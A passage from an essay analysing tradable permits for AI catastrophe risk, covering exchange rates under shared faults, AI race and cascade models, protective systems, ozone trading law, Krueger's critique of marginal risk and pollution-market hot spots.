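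An AI regulator would have the same reason to favour variety only if society could recover from one disaster but not from several together.

### A trade that raises the total

Suppose the regulator has issued 1,000 permits, and each of the ten systems uses 100 of them to cover its 1 percent. Half of each system's risk comes from the shared fault. One developer retires its system and sells the permits to a newcomer, whose system also has a standalone probability of 1 percent but does not have the shared fault. The certified estimates still sum to 10 percent. The total probability, however, is now

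1 − (1 − 0.005)(1 − 0.005)⁹(1 − 0.01) = 5.84 percent,

up from 5.36 percent.

Retiring the old system removed only the risk from its own faults, because the shared fault would still make the other nine systems fail. This lowered the total by 0.48 percentage points, to 4.89 percent. Adding the new system then raised the total by 0.95 points, since all its risk was new. For the total to stay unchanged, the new system's risk would have to be limited to 0.5 percent. The right exchange rate is therefore one half, meaning that two units of old risk must be given up for each unit of new risk added.

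The same trade has a different effect if the old systems share none of their risk or all of it:

| Part of each old system's risk that comes from the shared fault | Total before the trade | Total after the trade | Newcomer's risk that would leave the total unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.56% | 9.56% | 1% |
| Half | 5.36% | 5.84% | 0.5% |
| All | 1% | 1.99% | 0% |

In the last row, retiring one system does not lower the probability of catastrophe, and a one-for-one trade almost doubles it. In all three rows, the certified estimates sum to about 10 percent before and after the trade.

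One-for-one trading keeps the total at or below 10 percent, as the union bound guarantees, but it becomes expensive for developers if the regulator wants a lower total. Suppose the regulator wants R to stay at or below 5.36 percent. The ten half-shared systems already meet that target, but under one-for-one trading the regulator can guarantee it for every possible trade only by cutting the number of permits to 536. Each developer would then have to reduce its risk from 1 percent to 0.536 percent. If half of the remaining risk were still shared, the total would be about 2.9 percent, and the developers would have paid for far more safety than the regulator asked for. With accurate exchange rates, the regulator could hold the total at 5.36 percent and let the developers keep their current systems.

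One-for-one trading also rewards developers for protecting their systems against the shared fault even when this makes no one safer. Suppose one of the ten does so but keeps its own 0.5 percent risk. The overall probability of catastrophe does not change, since nine systems still have the fault, yet the developer can sell 50 permits. If all ten do the same and sell their spare permits to ten independent newcomers at 0.5 percent each, the certified estimates still sum to 10 percent, but the overall probability rises from 5.36 to 9.54 percent.

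Exchange rates based on marginal effects have the opposite defect. A developer that escapes the shared fault while others still have it earns no permits, and the last one to escape gets credit for the whole reduction. Yet the total would fall by 0.48 points if all ten escaped together and sold no permits.

The rates also leave some of the risk unassigned to any system. Withdrawing one half-shared system alone would lower the total by 0.476 points, which is that system's contribution. The ten contributions sum to 4.76 points, about 0.6 less than the total. Most of the unassigned risk is the shared fault, which no single withdrawal removes. If developers had to hold permits only for their contributions, the regulator would have to reserve part of the cap for the rest, as it would for harm from combinations of systems. *Risk Contracts* handles overlap within a single budget by letting a person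 subtract the risk of a whole set of correlated actions at once. It has no equivalent for two people whose separate budgets cover the same fault.

At an exchange rate of one half, retiring one independent system makes room for two equally risky systems that each share half their risk with other systems. A developer planning a new system could therefore halve the permits it needs by copying its rivals' training method, including the fault. This incentive is right if a single catastrophe would end everything, but dangerous if the number of catastrophes matters.

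Suppose instead that disasters are survivable and that harm grows with the square of their number, so that two disasters count as four and ten count as a hundred. The one-for-one trade now lowers expected harm from 0.55 to 0.46, because the shared fault affects nine systems instead of ten. The newcomer's standalone probability could rise to 8.5 percent before expected harm returned to its original level. The correct exchange rate has gone from one half to about 8.5, although the probabilities and shared causes haven't changed, so a regulator has to decide what the cap limits before anyone can calculate a rate.

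### Where the pollution analogy holds

Montgomery's rule also applies to catastrophe probabilities because it compares the effects of small changes, whatever makes those effects differ. EPA notes that trading ratios in water-quality markets may account for uncertainty about how much pollution a farm has prevented, or for differences between chemical forms of the same pollutant, as well as for location. A catastrophe regulator could similarly require extra permits from a developer whose certified estimate was less reliable.

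But pollution sources differ mainly in whom they harm. Two AI systems that could each cause human extinction threaten the same 8 billion people, wherever their developers are based. In this respect, their catastrophe probabilities are like carbon dioxide emissions, which do the same harm wherever they are released. Some AI catastrophes might be confined to one region, and then location would matter too.

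Permits shouldn't necessarily trade one for one even when AI systems threaten exactly the same people, because the systems' marginal effects on the total probability can differ depending on which causes of failure they share. If nine systems already have a fault, a tenth system with the same fault adds nothing to the total probability through that fault. A ton of carbon dioxide, by contrast, adds to the amount in the atmosphere whatever other plants emit. Montgomery's model doesn't account for overlap between sources, because pollution from different plants always adds up at a receptor point.

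The difference also affects how long a rate stays correct. Krupnick and colleagues list what determines a plant's transfer coefficients, including the height and diameter of its chimney, the temperature and speed of the gas, and the weather. None of these changes when a neighbouring plant closes. An AI system's weight, however, depends on the other systems in use. Each half-shared system counts for half its standalone probability as long as another system has the same fault. If nine of the ten were retired, the last would count for its full 1 percent.

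Fixed rates can work within this limit. Holland and Yates define a class of cases in which damage depends only on a weighted sum of emissions, with a constant weight for each source. In those cases the ratio of marginal damages is always the ratio of the weights, however much each source emits. The ten systems fit this pattern if the regulator measures probabilities in the logarithmic unit described earlier, because

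−ln(1 − R) = −ln(1 − s) − ln(1 − u₁) − … − ln(1 − u₁₀),

where uᵢ is the risk from system i's own faults. The shared fault appears once, as a constant, and everything else adds. Systems can enter, leave or repair their own faults without changing the weights, provided that at least one system always carries the shared fault and its probability stays the same.

The size of the participants also matters. A critic in the comments on *Risk Contracts* argues that carbon emitters are small enough relative to total emissions to treat the price as fixed. A regulator can likewise use a marginal rate for a trade that barely changes the total. But in a permit market for frontier AI, a single trade could involve a whole system. For such trades the regulator should calculate R with and without each system, because a derivative describes only small changes.

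Zones would be a simpler alternative to exchange rates. EPA lists them as an option for unevenly mixed pollutants, where trading can otherwise create hot spots. Polluters trade one for one within a zone, and in the version that Krupnick and colleagues analyse, they may not trade outside it. An AI regulator could put all the systems that share a fault in one zone. One-for-one trading within that zone would be neutral, because replacing one half-shared system with another that has the same fault would leave the total at 5.36 percent.

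Krupnick and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that zones work well. Smaller zones have fewer traders, which weakens competition and makes prices less certain. The regulator also has to decide how many permits each zone gets, and it can find the cheapest division only if it knows every plant's costs, which a market is supposed to make unnecessary. There are so few frontier developers that some AI zones might contain only one company, with nobody to trade with.

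### Risk-weighted permits for computing power

The closest existing proposal for AI comes from Christoph, whom the World Economic Forum describes as a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School working on the economics of AI governance. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes and cap the computing power available for them in each period. Developers would buy and sell permits for this computing power, and the number each developer needed would also depend on a risk multiplier informed by independent evaluations. A developer with strong safeguards and a low risk of misuse would need fewer permits per unit of computing than one with weak safeguards. Random audits and escalating penalties would enforce the system.

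Christoph's multiplier works like the trading ratio in Holland and Yates's model, where a source that emits e units must hold r × e permits and the regulator chooses r for each source. If one developer has a multiplier of 2 and another a multiplier of 1, the first can give up one unit of computing and the second can use two more units. Developers would have a financial reason to improve their safeguards, because a lower multiplier would leave them with spare permits to use or sell.

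However, these are exchange rates between amounts of computing, not necessarily between catastrophe probabilities. Suppose the regulator sets each multiplier in proportion to the system's standalone probability per unit of computing. An old system that used 1,000 units with a multiplier of 1 needs 1,000 permits, and so does a newcomer that used 500 units with a multiplier of 2. If 1,000 permits correspond to a standalone probability of 1 percent, the newcomer can replace the old system with the same number of permits. This trades standalone probability one for one, which in the half-shared example would raise the total from 5.36 to 5.84 percent.

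The multiplier does not account for this effect because it is set separately for each developer. An evaluation of one system can show that its safeguards are weak, but not that nine other systems have the same weakness. The regulator could in principle adjust the multipliers for overlap, but it would need tests that compare systems with each other, and it would have to revise the multipliers when other developers entered, left or changed their methods.

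Christoph compares the proposal to the rules that make banks hold more capital against riskier assets. Regulators deliberately built a similar simplification into those rules. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) explains that the capital a bank needs for a loan should depend only on that loan's risk, regardless of the bank's other loans, a property the committee calls portfolio invariance. The committee considered a calculation based on each bank's actual portfolio too complex for most banks and supervisors, and it left supervisors to deal separately with banks whose loans were poorly diversified.

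The bank formula partly accounts for shared causes. It assumes that all borrowers depend to some degree on one common factor, the state of the whole economy, and it sets capital for a year in which that factor is very unfavourable. The committee notes that essentially only models with a single common factor allow the capital for each loan to be calculated separately. These models also assume that a bank has very many small loans, so that risks specific to individual borrowers tend to cancel out.

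A permit market for frontier AI would not meet these conditions. The risks specific to each of ten systems do not cancel out, because any one system could cause the catastrophe that the cap is meant to prevent. Developers A and B might share a fault because they use the same training method, while B and C share a different fault because they rely on the same supplier. No single common factor would describe both overlaps, so the regulator would have to examine the systems together to find the right weight for any of them.

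## The case that no fixed rate holds: races, cascades and protective systems

Montgomery's exchange rates can stay fixed when a neighbouring plant opens or closes. But AI developers compete, and one with a close rival may test its system less before releasing it. The probability that a system causes a catastrophe then depends on which other systems exist, so an estimate made when there were two developers may be wrong when there are three.

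In the earlier example of ten systems with one shared fault, a newcomer left the probabilities of the other nine unchanged. If a newcomer does affect its rivals' probabilities, the sum changes by the newcomer's own probability plus the total change in its rivals'. That total change can be large, zero or negative, and an assessor who examines only the newcomer's system will miss it.

### How a race raises every team's risk

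*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' systems carry no risk in the model.

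A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. No team wants to change its safety level when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

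s = μ/(en),

or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − s.

With e = 1, a third team has the following effect:

| Maximum capability μ | Disaster with two teams | Disaster with three teams | Increase | Third team's own probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33.3% | 33.3 points | 11.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 points | 22.2% |

Each of the three teams wins a third of the time, so its own probability of causing a disaster is a third of the total. These probabilities add up exactly to the total, since only one team can win. When μ is 2, adding the third team raises the total by three times that team's own probability, because it makes the other two skimp on safety. When μ is 1, everyone is already skimping on safety. Adding the third team then raises the total by only three quarters of its own probability, because it also reduces its rivals'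 chances of winning.

More teams can make the race safer. If each team knows its own capability but not the others', only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the probability of disaster from 3.0 to 1.3 percent. With μ at 1, the same change raises it from 55.6 to 72.2 percent, so no fixed adjustment for extra teams would fit both races.

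The risk also depends on what teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. With two teams, full enmity and μ at 2, the probability of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capability, 33.3 percent if each knows only its own, and 41.7 percent if each knows both. If a regulator's published estimates revealed how close the rivals were, the permit market could therefore raise the risk it was meant to limit. But Armstrong and colleagues also find that public information can be safer than private information when enmity and μ are both low.

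The percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. In the model, the race has one finish line and one winner, and each team chooses its safety level once.

### Dividing resources between speed and safety

In a more recent model, from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of being first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. Safety lowers the risk of doom but slows the firm down. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and the risk of doom once AGI arrives goes up.

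The reason is that the first firm gets the prize, while a catastrophe hurts every firm regardless of who caused it. This also explains why firms still race when their number exceeds the critical market size, the threshold at which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for them. Dziuda writes in a University of Chicago Harris School article (2026) that a firm would suffer from a rival's catastrophe even if it stayed out, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

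Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom reverses when the number of firms passes a critical level. According to the University of Chicago Harris School, more resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each can then do more safety work alongside development. A regulator that measured this effect with three developers could therefore be wrong about both its direction and its size after several more had entered.

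Gan calculates how the number of labs affects the probability of catastrophe in a scenario where three labs racing at full speed face a 75 percent probability. With two labs the probability is 53 percent, and with four or five it is 81 percent. The third lab therefore adds 22 points, the fourth 6 and the fifth none. Gan assumes that the industry's danger at any given speed doesn't depend on the number of labs, so the whole increase comes from faster racing. The increase stops at four labs because by then each puts all the computing power it can into research. In another version, each lab adds its own danger. Labs may then race less hard as their number grows, but the total risk still rises with each one added, up to the five that Gan considers.

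Shared technology may also encourage racing. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms are more likely to rush out unsafe systems when their technologies are more alike. The exchange rate of one half in the ten-system example rewarded a developer for copying its rivals' training method. If copying also intensified the race, that reward would be too large. The paper also describes an opposite effect, in which firms delay entry to learn from their rivals' experiments.

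### A third developer enters

In a permit market, the cost of a race can fall on the wrong firms. Suppose firms A and B each have a system with a 1 percent probability of catastrophe, and the regulator has issued 300 permits, which cap the total at 3 percent. A and B hold 100 each. A newcomer, C, buys the remaining 100 and releases a system certified at 1 percent. To keep up, A and B shorten their testing, which raises the probability for each of their systems by 0.3 percentage points.

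| | A | B | C | Sum | Permits required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before C enters | 1.0% | 1.0% | | 2.0% | 200 |
| After, with old estimates for A and B | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 3.6% | 300 |
| After, with new estimates for A and B | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 3.6% | 360 |

C has added 1.6 points but paid for only 1. If the assessor doesn't update the old estimates, every developer appears to comply. But the total probability, assuming the systems fail independently, is 3.56 percent, which is above the cap. The union bound still holds for the true probabilities, but the certified estimates are now below them.

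If the assessor revises the estimates, A and B need 60 more permits between them. Only 300 permits exist, so they must buy some from C or make their systems safer. The permits then cover the estimated risk again, but C still pays for only 100 of them. At 3 million dollars each, the 60 extra permits would cost A and B 180 million dollars for risk that C's entry caused. Entry is then cheaper than it should be, which may attract too many entrants.

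A and B may not be the wrong firms to charge, since nobody forced them to test less and making them pay gives them a reason not to. If permits were expensive enough, A and B might test as much as before and accept a smaller market share. The case for charging C is stronger when A and B have no such choice, for example if attackers use C's system to find weaknesses in A's.

The regulator could try an exchange rate. To keep the total roughly the same, other developers would have to give up 1.6 points for C's 1 point, a rate of 0.625 points for C per point given up. This rate works for other entrants only if their effect on A and B is proportional to their own probability. But A and B may be responding to C's products rather than to its risk. If so, a safer system certified at 0.2 percent would provoke the same response and add 0.8 points in total, for a rate of 0.25. With nine rivals instead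 of two, the original system would add 3.7 points, for a rate of 0.27.

The effect of C's entry also depends on which developer sells it the permits. If the seller leaves the market, its departure may relieve the pressure on A and B as much as C's arrival adds to it. If the seller has repaired its system and stays in the race, there is no such relief, but the regulator would record the same sale.

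A supporter of one-for-one trading could answer that estimates need only be upper bounds. The assessor could certify A at the highest probability it would reach against any rivals the regulator might admit. This would keep the guarantee but require A to hold more permits. If up to eight newcomers could enter and each would raise A's probability by 0.3 points, A would need 340 permits today instead of 100.

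### Catastrophes that need several systems

Some catastrophes need more than one AI system. One system might find weaknesses in a country's power grid but be unable to exploit them, while another might be able to exploit them but not find them. Suppose systems A and B each have a 0.5 percent probability of causing a catastrophe alone, and the probability of a catastrophe that needs both is 0.2 percent. If no two of these catastrophes happen in the same period, the total probability is 1.2 percent, but the certified estimates for A and B sum to only 1.0 percent.

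Charging each developer for its contribution doesn't solve this. If either A or B withdrew, the total would fall by 0.7 points, so their contributions sum to 1.4, which is more than the total. When systems share a fault, as in the ten-system example, their contributions sum to less than the total. A market with both cases would have errors in both directions, which would cancel only by chance.

A reserve for joint catastrophes would have to grow faster than the number of systems. If each pair of systems carries 0.01 points of joint risk, the reserve would be 3 permits for three systems and 45 for ten. One-for-one trading lets a large developer sell its permits to several small ones, which would increase the number of pairs without changing the sum of the certified estimates.

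A similar difficulty arises when a disaster requires several safeguards to fail. If two monitoring systems each miss an attack 10 percent of the time, independently, both miss it 1 percent of the time. Improving the first so that it misses only 5 percent lowers the chance that both miss by 0.5 percentage points. If the second monitor missed half of all attacks, the same improvement would lower that chance by 2.5 points. The benefit of improving one monitor therefore depends on the other's miss rate and changes whenever that rate does.

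### Shared shocks and cascades

One system's failure can also cause others to fail. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) analyse fleets of AI agents, systems that act on their own instead of only answering questions. A bank might run hundreds of them on the same underlying model. The paper's parameters are illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee call fitting them to real deployments the central open problem.

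They start with a common shock, such as a faulty update to the model that all the agents use. Each agent's harm is the sum of its own errors and its share of the shock. In a large fleet the errors average out, but the shock does not. To measure this, they use expected shortfall, the average harm in the worst outcomes. If the shock has probability p and costs each agent M, and an agent's own errors cost m on average, then the average harm per agent in the worst fraction w of outcomes approaches

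Mp/w + m

as the fleet grows, provided that p is no larger than w. For example, let a shock with a probability of 1 percent cost each agent 100 units, and let its own errors cost 1 unit on average. The overall average harm is 2 units per agent, but the average over the worst 5 percent of outcomes is 21. It stays near 21 whether the fleet has a thousand agents or a million. Without the shock, it would fall towards 1.

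This floor limits what diversification can achieve, but it does not rule out fixed exchange rates. It is a floor on average harm in bad outcomes, not on the probability of a catastrophe. The ten-system example also had a fault whose probability does not depend on the number of systems, and constant weights could account for it.

The next version of the model adds interaction between agents. Each agent's harm also includes a fraction λ of the average harm of the others, as when one trading program sells because the rest are selling. Because each agent responds to an average that its own behaviour helps determine, harm is a fixed point (a level consistent with itself) instead of a simple sum. The solution is the average harm without interaction divided by 1 − λ, so a λ of 0.5 doubles the harm.

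One-for-one trading would still be possible if λ were constant and the same for every agent. Each unit of an agent's own harm would then add the same amount to the fleet's total, and the regulator could issue fewer permits to compensate. But Nagaraj and Lee also let λ rise under stress, when agents may defer more to each other. If it rises from 0.2 to 0.6, each unit of an agent's own harm adds 2.5 units to the fleet's total instead of 1.25. They prove that this rise creates a risk that does not shrink as the fleet grows, even if every agent runs a different model and no two share a fault.

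Contagion is the clearest case where fixed rates fail. Suppose each agent is connected to c others on average, and a compromised agent compromises each of them with probability q. The product cq, called the branching ratio, is roughly the number of agents that each compromised agent goes on to compromise. Outbreaks die out if cq is below 1, but if it is above 1, an outbreak can spread to a fixed share S of even a very large fleet, where S solves S = 1 − e^(−cqS).

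| Branching ratio | How far an outbreak from one agent spreads |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 agents on average |
| 0.9 | 10 agents on average |
| 1.1 | up to 18% of the fleet |
| 2 | up to 80% of the fleet |

Below the threshold, the average outbreak has 1/(1 − cq) agents. Raising the branching ratio cq from 0.50 to 0.51 increases that average by 0.04 agents, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.91 increases it by 1.1, about 27 times as much. An exchange rate calculated when the fleet was far from the threshold would badly understate the danger of the same change close to it.

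Agents can pass on a problem through a technical weakness or by persuading each other with misleading messages. Assessing these two channels separately could miss the threshold above which an outbreak can spread widely. Under a condition stated in the paper, the two branching ratios add. If each is 0.6, an inspector who checked only one channel would expect outbreaks to die out, but the combined ratio is 1.2, and an outbreak can reach 31 percent of the fleet.

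These results are limits for very large fleets, so they apply to the running copies of released models but not directly to a market of three to ten developers. A permit for one model would cover thousands of copies, and the danger from those copies would depend partly on how they were connected to the copies of rival models.

### Systems that make other systems safer

A new AI system can also lower the risk from rival systems instead of raising it. It might find and repair security flaws, detect attacks by other systems, or do safety research that every developer can use. Its developer could ask for credits, meaning extra permits that it could sell.

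Suppose such a system has a 0.2 percent probability of causing a catastrophe and lowers the probability for each of ten other systems by 0.05 percentage points. Its net effect is −0.3 points, so the regulator could award its developer 30 permits. If there were only three other systems, the same system would have a net effect of +0.05 points, and its developer would have to buy 5 permits.

Credits can also count the same reduction twice. If the protective system makes the ten others safer, the assessor lowers their estimates, and their developers can sell 50 permits. If the protective system's developer also receives credit for those 50, the same reduction is sold twice, and buyers can add twice as much risk as was removed. The regulator has to choose whether to credit whoever provides the protection or those who benefit from it.

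Developers may respond to the protection by racing faster, which would cancel some of it. In Gan's model, making safety research 25 percent more productive would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if the labs kept to their old speed. But the labs speed up because development is safer, so the probability falls only to 66 percent. For the larger improvements that Gan tests, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the gain. If the same happened in the example with ten systems, the gross reduction of 50 permits would shrink to between 33 and 37.

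The kind of protection matters too. Nagaraj and Lee assume that detection comes too late to stop an irreversible act, and prove from this that detecting problems afterwards does not lower the floor for irreversible harm. On that assumption, a monitoring system would count as protection only against disasters that people can interrupt or repair.

A developer might protect people by entering the race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can improve welfare in some environments, because it offers a safer route to AGI and may lead private firms to be more careful. In Gan's model, if one of three labs slows almost to a halt, its rivals cut the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50 to 35 percent. If a lab slows only slightly, its rivals also slow down when the prize is large enough compared with what every surviving lab is worth anyway,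 and otherwise they speed up. The same act of restraint could therefore earn a credit in one market and not in another.

### Ozone and the limits of a trading ratio

The effect of cutting an air pollutant can also change sign. Ground-level ozone forms when nitrogen oxides and volatile organic compounds, such as petrol vapour and solvents, react in sunlight. Cutting nitrogen oxides lowers ozone where they are scarce relative to the organic compounds, but a small cut can raise ozone where they are plentiful, because they also destroy it. The US Clean Air Act therefore excuses some sources from offsetting their nitrogen oxide emissions if the air would be better without the reductions.

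In 2018 the EPA nevertheless issued a rule that let states trade the two kinds of pollutant against each other. States could use default ratios, case-by-case ratios, or both, as long as the trade was at least as good for ozone levels as a cut in the same pollutant. In the agency's example, a factory in a moderately polluted area wants to emit 200 more tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The law there requires offsets of 1.15 to 1, or 230 tons. At an assumed trading ratio of 5, the factory could instead pay for a cut of 1,150 tons in organic compounds.

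The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down this part of the rule on January 29, 2021, in *Sierra Club v. Environmental Protection Agency*. It held that the law does not allow such trades as offsets, because a source that emits more of a pollutant must obtain reductions in "such air pollutant". The judges read those words as referring to the organic compounds, or to nitrogen oxides where the requirement extends to them, and not to ozone.

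The ruling is therefore little evidence about whether a good trading ratio is possible. The environmental groups that sued had also argued that the EPA had no rational basis for the programme, but the D.C. Circuit did not need to decide that. The chemistry is the closer parallel to AI. A single national ratio would reward some cuts in nitrogen oxides that make the air worse, just as a single rate for new AI developers would have the wrong sign whenever a new developer made the race safer. Case-by-case ratios could avoid this if regulators understood local conditions well enough.

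### Reassessing often and charging for entry

These arguments count against fixed exchange rates, so a supporter of trading could accept them and have the regulator recalculate the rates. When C entered, the sum of the true probabilities rose 0.6 points above the cap. If the risk is spread evenly over the year, an excess of that size adds 0.15 points of risk if the regulator corrects it after three months, and 0.05 points if it does so after one. Reassessment works best when risk changes gradually. A network of agents that crosses the contagion threshold between two assessments might cause a catastrophe before the second one.

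Faster monitoring can also change how developers behave. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms that would each stop developing if the other did. If each firm learns only after a long delay that its rival has stopped, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain. If the delay is short enough, both always stop eventually, and the technology overshoots the safer stopping point by only about as much as it advances during the delay. But if each firm suspects that its rival may never stop, shortening the delay somewhat can make things worse at first, because each prefers to wait for the other to stop first.

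Reassessment does not settle who should pay for C's entry. An entry charge could make C hold permits for the risk it adds to A and B as well as for its own. In the example, C would need 160 permits, and the regulator would assign 60 of them to cover the increases at A and B. Only 100 are available under the cap, so C would have to persuade A or B to free up permits, or enter with a system certified at 0.4 percent if A and B still responded the same way. *Self-Funded Pigovian Matchmaker*, a related proposal, would tax participants on how much they speed up the race and spend the money on alignment research.

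To set the charge, the regulator has to forecast how A and B will react, and the race models' predictions differ widely. The regulator could set a high provisional charge and return part of it at the next assessment if A and B have kept up their testing.

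## The case for a limit on every system instead of trade

A regulator that cannot forecast how rivals will react to each other could set a limit for every system instead of trying to price those reactions into permits. No developer could buy permits to exceed its limit, however safe its competitors became. Many safety rules already work this way. Koessler and colleagues note that in US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. An aircraft maker that misses this target cannot pay a rival with safer planes to make up the difference.

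### Other developers' recklessness

The AI researcher David Krueger gives three arguments in *marginal risk is bs* that support a limit on every system. All three are objections to using marginal risk, the amount by which a new system raises the danger above a baseline, when that baseline includes the dangerous systems other developers are building.

Suppose a laboratory's poor security gives it a 1 percent chance each month of starting a pandemic, and a second laboratory is just as careless. Krueger makes the moral argument that the second laboratory's carelessness does not excuse the first's. In this example, the first laboratory's marginal risk is also nearly as high as its standalone risk. If the laboratories are independent, the chance of at least one pandemic is 1.99 percent a month, so each adds 0.99 percentage points to the other's 1 percent. The moral argument matters when catastrophes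 overlap, because a system's marginal risk can then be close to zero while its standalone probability is high.

Biosecurity regulators sometimes take other laboratories' work into account. GovAI notes that if several laboratories already work with a virus, people may consider the risk added by another laboratory relatively low. But those laboratories operate under strict oversight, and frontier AI developers do not.

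Krueger next argues that small increases add up. A developer whose next model would add too much risk can release two models that each add half as much. If ten companies each raise the risk by 1 percent of its current level every month, the risk is about 10 percent higher after one month and 3.3 times as high after a year, although no single step looks alarming. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also warns that using existing models as the baseline could lead to exponential growth in the overall risk.

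Finally, Krueger calls the practice anti-cooperative, because a policy based on marginal risk takes the other developers' conduct as given.

A permit market with a fixed cap avoids some of this criticism. The cap stops small increases from accumulating, and setting one is a form of coordination. A buyer can add risk only if another developer has reduced its own, so the buyer is not using anyone else's recklessness as an excuse. But the people exposed to the risk receive none of the money, and a buyer can still create a risk that would be unacceptable if it were the only developer.

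Krueger's arguments count more against exchange rates than against one-for-one trading. If the rates are based on marginal effects, a developer needs fewer permits when its rivals' systems have the same fault, so it benefits from their recklessness.

### Three developers and one winner

Krueger estimated in a post that with three to ten frontier developers, the marginal risk from one developer should be only three to ten times lower than the total risk. A commenter replied with an example in which the difference is much larger.

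In a hypothetical race between three developers, each has an independent 80 percent chance of building a superintelligent AI that could kill everyone. Each has only a 10 percent chance of having aligned its AI by the time it is built, meaning that the AI will not kill everyone. All three developers are equally likely to finish first, and the first system decides the outcome. If it is aligned, it prevents later systems from causing a catastrophe.

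With three developers, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 percent. The winner's system is misaligned nine times in ten, so the probability of catastrophe is 0.9 × 99.2 percent, or 89.28 percent.

| Developers | At least one builds the system | Catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| Two | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| Three | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

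The third developer would impose a 72 percent risk if it were alone, but it adds only 2.88 points to the risk from the other two, or one thirty-first of the total. The commenter concludes that nearly all the danger came with the first developer, so dividing the total by the number of developers badly overstates what one of them adds.

Krueger accepted the correction and noted that the original estimate is more accurate when risks are small. If each developer had a 1 percent chance of building the system instead of 80 percent, the total risk would be 2.67 percent and the third developer would add 0.88 points, almost exactly a third of that.

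The correction does not make the third developer's conduct acceptable. The commenter calls the scenario terrible and agrees that a marginal calculation ignores the possibility of coordination. In the example, any of the three developers could say that its withdrawal would lower the risk by only 2.88 points. Those contributions sum to 8.64 points, but the total risk is 89.28, so about 80 points are not attributed to any developer. A rule that allowed every system with a marginal risk below 3 points would permit all three, whereas a limit of 1 percent on each system's standalone probability would permit none, and the risk would be zero.

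Permits would reproduce the disagreement. The third developer would need 7,200 permits for its standalone probability but only 288 for its contribution.

Krueger also observes that when a single project is this dangerous, its developer may not want to go ahead even if no one else does. The problem then resembles a stag hunt, in which each party prefers to hold back as long as it trusts the others to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would do better by going ahead whatever the others did. Common limits help in both cases, but in a stag hunt their role is mostly to reassure each party that the others will hold back.

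Another commenter replied that people at AI companies believe they are improving the odds, and do not defend their work by saying that it adds little risk. To test this in the example, suppose the third developer has a 50 percent chance of aligning its system while the others still have 10 percent. Each wins 33.07 percent of the time, so the probability of catastrophe is 33.07 percent × (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.5), or 76.1 percent. The third developer has lowered the risk by 10.3 percentage points, although its own system would carry a 40 percent risk if it were alone.

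A limit on that developer's system would therefore make everyone less safe if the other two carried on. If the limit also stopped them, it would remove the risk. Much of the dispute is about whether a regulator can stop all the developers or only the ones that obey. Every developer also has a reason to claim that it is the careful one, and an assessor would have to verify how it compares with its rivals before accepting the claim.

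### Hot spots in pollution markets

A limit on every system would also prevent hot spots, where trading lets harm concentrate even when the overall cap is met. Critics of pollution markets have long feared that permits would flow to factories in poor or minority neighbourhoods. The best-studied case is RECLAIM, a market in nitrogen oxide permits that opened in the Los Angeles area in 1994 with 392 facilities. It replaced more than 40 rules that had set requirements for each kind of facility.

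*What Do Emissions Markets Deliver and to Whom?* (Fowlie, Holland and Mansur, 2011) compared RECLAIM facilities with similar ones elsewhere in California that still had to follow conventional rules. It matched each facility to three others in the same industry with similar emissions before the market opened, then compared the changes between 1990–93 and 2004–05. Emissions at RECLAIM facilities fell by about 20 percent more, relative to their original level. The size of the reduction was not significantly related to neighbourhood income or ethnic make-up. A few neighbourhoods had higher emissions than the comparison predicted, but these had fewer poor and minority households than average.

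Fowlie and colleagues counted the people living within a fixed distance of each facility, as if pollution spread evenly in all directions. *Benefits, Costs, and Distributional Outcomes in an Environmental Market* (Deschenes and Weber, 2025) reports that Grainger and Ruangmas repeated the comparison in 2018 with a model of how air carries pollution. With that model, they found that higher-income areas received larger reductions, and that Black residents gained relative to white residents while Hispanic residents lost. These results excluded power plants, and when Grainger and Ruangmas included them, they found no significant link to any group. Mansur and Sheriff, in *Do Pollution Markets Harm Low-Income and Minority Communities?*, found that trading under RECLAIM benefited every demographic group and spread emissions more equitably than conventional rules would have.

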